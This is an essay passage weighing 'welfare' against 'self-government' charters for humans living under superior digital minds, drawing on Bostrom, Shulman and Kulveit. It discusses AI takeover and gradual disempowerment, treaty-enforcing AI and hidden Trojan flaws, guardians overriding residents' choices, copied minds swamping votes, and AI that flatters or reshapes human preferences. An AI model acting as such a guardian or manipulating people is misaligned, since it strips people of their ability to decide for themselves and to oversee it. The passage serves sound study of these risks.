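- Superior minds correctly calculate that there is a 2% chance of a landslide in the next ten years, which would kill a quarter of the people living in the town. They want everyone to move and offer better houses elsewhere.
- They develop an injection against a disease that is not infectious and would otherwise kill one adult in 200. They want every adult to have it.
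- They propose to halve the humans' share, because super-beneficiaries would gain far more from the other half.

Suppose that where people may refuse, three quarters of the town agree to move and nine tenths of adults accept the injection.

| Event | Welfare charter | Self-government charter |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Everyone moves, and the landslide threatens nobody | 5,000 people stay, with about 25 expected deaths |
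| Injection | All 16,000 adults have it, and nobody dies | 1,600 adults refuse, and about 8 of them die |
| Cut in the share | The share falls to 0.005% | The share stays at 0.01% unless humans agree to sell |

About 33 more people are expected to die under the self-government charter than under the welfare charter. The welfare charter saves those lives by dragging some people out of their homes and holding others down for an injection. The residents also don't know whether the calculations are correct. Under the self-government charter, they can ask other systems to check the slope and take the guardian to court if the map turns out to be wrong. Those who move are entitled to compensation and, where possible, to return.

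The first cut would make almost no difference to anyone's comfort, since humans would still own 50,000 times what people own today. But under the welfare charter the guardian could use the same argument again, and each halving would look about as harmless as the last. After seventeen halvings, humanity as a whole would be poorer than it is today. Under the self-government charter, a super-beneficiary that valued the resources so highly could offer humans something in return, and they might well accept.

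### Which additions matter most?

The additions in the self-government charter depend on one another. Without secure legal capacity, superior minds could declare the 5,000 people on the slope incompetent and move them anyway. Without ownership, the superior minds could stop paying anybody who stayed. Without an independent court, they could decide for themselves what counted as consent.

The consent clauses in the Sioux and Kiowa treaties failed because the Sioux depended on rations and the Kiowa had no court that would enforce theirs. This suggests that if the people negotiating a floor cannot get everything, they should put legal capacity, ownership and an independent court before consent. A people with money, standing and a fair court could probably win further powers later, as tribes have won some control over federal programmes.

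Information is the hardest addition to secure, because no previous ward had a guardian whose reasons might be beyond any human's understanding. A way out matters least to humanity as a whole if superior minds run everything beyond the border, but it matters very much to a person whose own human town treats her badly.

### Harm that a guardian would have prevented

The 33 expected deaths are the strongest objection to the self-government charter, and its defenders should not explain them away. These people would have lived under the other charter. The Committee defends a right "to take risks and make mistakes", and most countries let adults smoke and climb mountains. But a superior mind could fairly reply that it has a painless way to prevent such deaths, which most countries lack.

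Better design would reduce the harm considerably. If the town installed a warning system that gave people time to escape nine landslides in ten, the expected deaths would fall from 25 to two or three. The town could order a short evacuation itself, as human governments do. If nine people in ten already accept the injection, a doctor whom the others know might persuade some of them. These measures would still not prevent harm to people who hear good advice from someone they trust and refuse it.

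Children are a harder case because they did not choose the risk. About 1,000 of the people who stay on the slope would probably be children, and five of the 25 expected deaths would be theirs. The Committee treats children differently. Under the Convention, their best interests are a primary consideration, and their views count according to their age and maturity. A floor could let its court order a safe cure for a child with a fatal disease. The landslide risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year for each child. Few courts today would take a child from her parents or force a family to move for a risk of that size, though a much higher risk would justify both.

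Residents who still thought too many people were dying could vote to hand over the town's medicine to the superior minds for ten years, and take it back if they changed their minds. Those who disagreed could move to another town. Under the welfare charter, residents who wanted the opposite arrangement could not vote for it.

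## Could such guarantees hold against the minds that grant them?

The self-government charter kept 5,000 people on their slope only because the superior minds obeyed it. If those minds could repeal it whenever they liked, the residents would be staying by permission. The Kiowa had a written right to refuse the sale of their reservation, and the Supreme Court let Congress cancel it in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*. Humans whose charter could be repealed in the same way might be wards from the start, whatever the text said.

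Every constitution depends partly on powerful people choosing not to break it, so it matters a great deal how hard this one would be to break. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to stop one side from trampling the other once they have made the bargain.

The speed of digital minds adds to the difficulty. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property were as frequent as they have been historically, but on digital timescales, a normal human life would contain an implausible number of them. Suppose a country has one such upheaval a century, and a society of digital minds gets through a century of history in about five weeks. A person who lived to eighty would have to keep her property through about 800 upheavals. The comparison is crude, because armies and factories cannot speed up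 as much as thoughts can, but a guarantee would clearly need to be far more durable than any constitution so far.

### Minds made to keep the promise

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives, want to keep the arrangement, and design their successors to want the same. This addresses the motive behind many broken promises. American voters wanted land promised to Native nations, and their government took it. A majority that wanted humans to keep their share would have no reason to take it and would resist anyone who tried.

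But opponents of the floor could be mass-produced too. Suppose 90 billion digital minds favour the floor and 10 billion oppose it. If each opponent made nine copies of itself, the opponents would win a vote by 100 billion to 90 billion. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must either regulate the making of such minds or give up one person, one vote. One option is to make a creator share its vote with its copies, a rule that humans would probably adopt if they could clone voters. The floor would then also depend on that rule, which the majority could change.

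Loyalty might also fade. If a new generation of minds appeared every month, and each redesign carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the commitment for good, the commitment would more likely than not be gone within 58 years. Better checking could cut this risk sharply. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving earlier states of digital minds, which could approve or veto later changes to themselves. The same method might catch a generation whose commitment had begun to weaken.

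The guarantees could also fail in a subtler way, without any change in the minds' motives. Minds that sincerely wanted humans to do well would support a welfare floor, but they might conclude that humans would do better without the right to refuse an injection. To protect self-government, they would have to want humans to make their own decisions, even bad ones. That is an odder goal than human welfare, and probably harder to specify.

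Even if the minds stay loyal, they would still dominate humans on Sparrow's view, which requires that humans be able to overthrow them. The minds would want to keep their promises but could still break them. This view seems right about the majority as a whole, because humans could do nothing if it changed its mind. It is less convincing about any single mind or faction, since one that tried to seize human land would meet resistance from billions of others. Creating loyal minds could therefore remove some domination and make it unlikely that the remaining power would be used to harm humans.

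### Would the supporters have a complaint?

To judge whether this would wrong the new minds, Shulman and Bostrom compare them to human children. Parents routinely teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes to produce that respect, because the method bypasses the child's own will. The philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel have raised similar worries.

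Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also suffer because her installed loyalty clashed with the rest of her character, but a digital mind could perhaps have a mild preference for the floor that never interfered with anything else it did.

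Programmers must choose because there is no default, but that doesn't entitle them to choose whatever suits them. The lack of inner conflict is also weak evidence that nobody has been wronged, since Cochrane's enslaved woman, raised to want only to serve, had none either. A better defence of the preference is that leaving humans 0.01% of all resources would take almost nothing from each digital mind. Each could do as it liked with the rest of its life, whereas the enslaved woman gave up her whole life to serve.

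Humans may lose the minds' support if the minds can reconsider it, but minds that cannot reconsider it lack part of the ability to form and revise their own idea of a good life, which is the ability that gives human adults their claim against guardians. Humans would then be securing their own self-government by restricting that of the minds. The fairest version would probably let a digital mind stop believing in the floor and campaign against it, while the law still forbade it to break the terms. Human constitutions treat dissenters in much the same way, and they sometimes fall when too many people dissent.

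### Treaty bots

Bostrom and Shulman also propose "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Such a system could apply terms that need judgement, such as a guardian's duty to consult a town properly, and exact copying could preserve its commitment for a very long time. For many jobs, it would need at least human-level intelligence.

Two parties that distrust each other could build the system together, so that both understood how it worked. This fails if one of them cannot spot a "Trojan horse", a hidden flaw that the other has planted. Humans negotiating with superior minds would be in that position. Alternatively, humans could design the system and the superior minds could inspect it. Humans would then have no planted flaws to fear, but they might be unable to build anything strong enough, and the superior minds would learn about every mistake the humans had made.

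Building the system before the gap opens would help with the design, but the system would then have to restrain minds that kept improving after it was finished. If it never changed, those minds would eventually find a way round it, and if it improved itself, humans would lose the ability to check it.

An enforcer able to stop superior minds would also be a superior mind with great power over humans. That could still be an improvement, since a system that only enforced a list of terms would control much less of human life than a guardian that also decided what people should eat. Permanent enforcement is also dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could preserve minority rights or tyranny, and they warn against making many permanent choices early. If the guaranteed minimum relied on a bad definition of "human", its permanence would make the mistake hard to correct.

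### Guardians that watch one another

If several superior minds shared power, each might stop the others from abusing humans. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent while Britain and France colonised its neighbours, partly because each preferred a Siamese buffer to a border with the other. Siam still had to give up Laos and other territory.

Rivals can also make a deal at the expense of the weak. In 1884–85, European governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory without including any African rulers. Superior minds might find such deals easier to make than nineteenth-century diplomats did. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to make agreements more enforceable, which would help cartels as well as treaties. They also expect that a society with access to resources in space could outgrow one without it until the smaller one was powerless, so a balance of power among guardians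 might not last.

Guardians would need to verify one another, and that may be circular. The researcher Tom Davidson describes the problem in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. One country's AI would have to inspect all the code and training data of another country's AI, and the other country would refuse because nobody had verified the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal for inspecting private computers offers a partial answer. The inspector would be a digital mind whose code anyone could read, and it would erase its memory after reporting whether it had found a crime. The country under inspection would still need to know that the inspector was running that code.

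Checks of this kind would work best if at least one powerful mind gained something from human independence, as Britain and France did from Siam's. A guardian with no stake would have little reason to risk a conflict over something as small as a town's school timetable.

### A share fixed in advance

Humans should get better terms if they settle their share and their powers while they still have something to bargain with, but owning a lot at the start does not guarantee influence later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

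Davidson, a critic of that paper, thinks ownership could hold up better. The state could tax AI companies, give everybody a sum of money, and require people by law to invest it and spend only the return. People would then keep receiving an income without a new act of generosity every year. AI advisers could manage the investments, so people would not need to know how to invest.

A commenter on his essay points out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If machines did all the work, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single successful seizure of their property might be enough to leave them destitute. Property also needs courts and police to protect it. Humans would be safer if they had something the stronger party needed, which historically has been their labour.

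### When nobody needs people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their societies without any AI planning to take over. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, but also simply by being needed. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and because they have money to spend, firms make what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators cannot ignore everybody. Ideas need living people to spread them, so ideas that destroy their believers tend to die out.

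If machines did most of this work better, the pressure would weaken everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. An automated police force would not refuse orders and might break up protests before they began.

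In the milder version, people stay rich and comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which have more elaborate art, wider audiences and closer ties with one another than before, but remain marginal within modern states. In the worst version, people live like cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence", and might eventually lose even the food and housing.

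Fixing one problem can worsen another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they think. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI systems may own or decide, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates to represent individuals. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because limits that sacrifice more value are more tempting to evade, and countries that accept them may fall behind those that do not. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

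A guaranteed minimum could fail without anyone breaking its terms. A human town could keep its court, its property and its list of reserved powers while the minds around it gradually lost any reason to listen to it.

### Would people really lose control this way?

Davidson doubts that the process is a separate danger. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income from their work goes to human owners, and a few politicians, executives and investors will have strong reasons to keep control. The likely result is a small human elite with enormous power, which would be bad but would not disempower everyone. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, without AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by such systems. He adds that because the process is gradual, people could respond as they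 came to understand it.

He also makes a reasonable case against his own view. With many competing companies and countries, people might increasingly prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term losses. Those who wanted accurate warnings would be a shrinking minority. He finds this scenario coherent but not very likely.

Kulveit replies that formal power can outlast real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors have done since about the thirteenth century, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objects that kings did not give up power peacefully, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This weakens the example as evidence for a peaceful decline, but the example still shows that a title can survive after the power has gone, which is what matters for a written floor.

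Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-motivated AI could be good for people, and that refusing might be a grave mistake. He compares human decision-makers to a ten-year-old. He may well be right about outcomes, but this is the argument for guardianship again, and an elite that followed it would place everyone else, not just itself, under guardians.

Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual scenarios. He argues that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without real opposition. People act on what they believe is happening, as when frightened customers bring down a healthy bank by withdrawing their money. They may resist AI, organise against it or fight over it, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

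History supports Jedlička's point that people notice and resist, as the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache men who petitioned Congress did. Their petition failed partly because Congress did not need them for anything. His objection is therefore strongest while humans still staff the economy and the army, when a movement might win a floor. It is much weaker for the later period, when humans would no longer be needed but the floor would still have to hold.

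### A council that always takes advice

A town could lose the practical power to govern itself even if superior minds wanted it to stay independent. Suppose its council has a free adviser that is nearly always right, and the council sensibly always follows the advice. After thirty years, no councillor has planned a drain or balanced a budget. The town can still reject the advice, much as a British monarch can in theory refuse assent to a bill, though none has since 1708.

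People might lose the skills even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people have less reason to learn a job once they expect a machine to do it, so training declines before the machine is ready. Young people in a town would have little reason to study hydraulics if they expected a better engineer to overrule them.

Taking good advice does not make anyone a ward, and Davidson is right that refusing it on principle would be foolish. The danger is that the council becomes unable to manage without the adviser. One remedy is practice, as when airline pilots land by hand to keep their skills. A town could make some decisions unaided each year and accept somewhat worse results. This would be sensible for parks and school timetables, where mistakes do little harm, but reckless for flood defences. The town would therefore remain most dependent on the adviser in the matters where deciding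 alone would cause the most deaths.

### Voting for a guardian

People might also come to want a guardian. A charter that requires human consent protects people only while they would refuse, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that powerful AI systems may find people easy to persuade. They also describe a trap in which someone accepts a change to her motives without foreseeing its drawbacks, and the new motives then make her unwilling to change back. A town that handed over its hospitals for ten years could go through something similar without any trickery, because by the tenth year everybody would be healthier and its young adults would barely remember another system.

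Persuasion can also be honest. One commenter on Davidson's essay notes that French aristocrats read Voltaire, and that some writers like him sincerely convinced them to give up power, he thinks because the writers were largely right. He suspects that human independence could survive even if its supporters paid for only 1% of what people read and watched, because a small budget might buy material about as engaging as anything else, and their message would then win if people preferred it.

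His argument assumes that preferences stay fixed while the material competes for them. Kulveit answers a similar claim by saying that culture largely creates those preferences. A guardian might change its wards' preferences without any arguments, just by being kind, amusing and right for years.

A floor that forbade people to choose a guardian would itself be a kind of guardian, but it could keep the choice from becoming permanent. Powers that a town had handed over would return after a fixed term unless the residents voted to renew the arrangement, and nobody could sign them away for the next generation. The residents would also need an alternative to compare with the guardian. If a town ran its own hospital for a year before each renewal vote, its medicine would be worse that year, and some people might die because of it. But a vote to keep the guardian would then be much better evidence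 of consent than a vote by people who had never known anything else.
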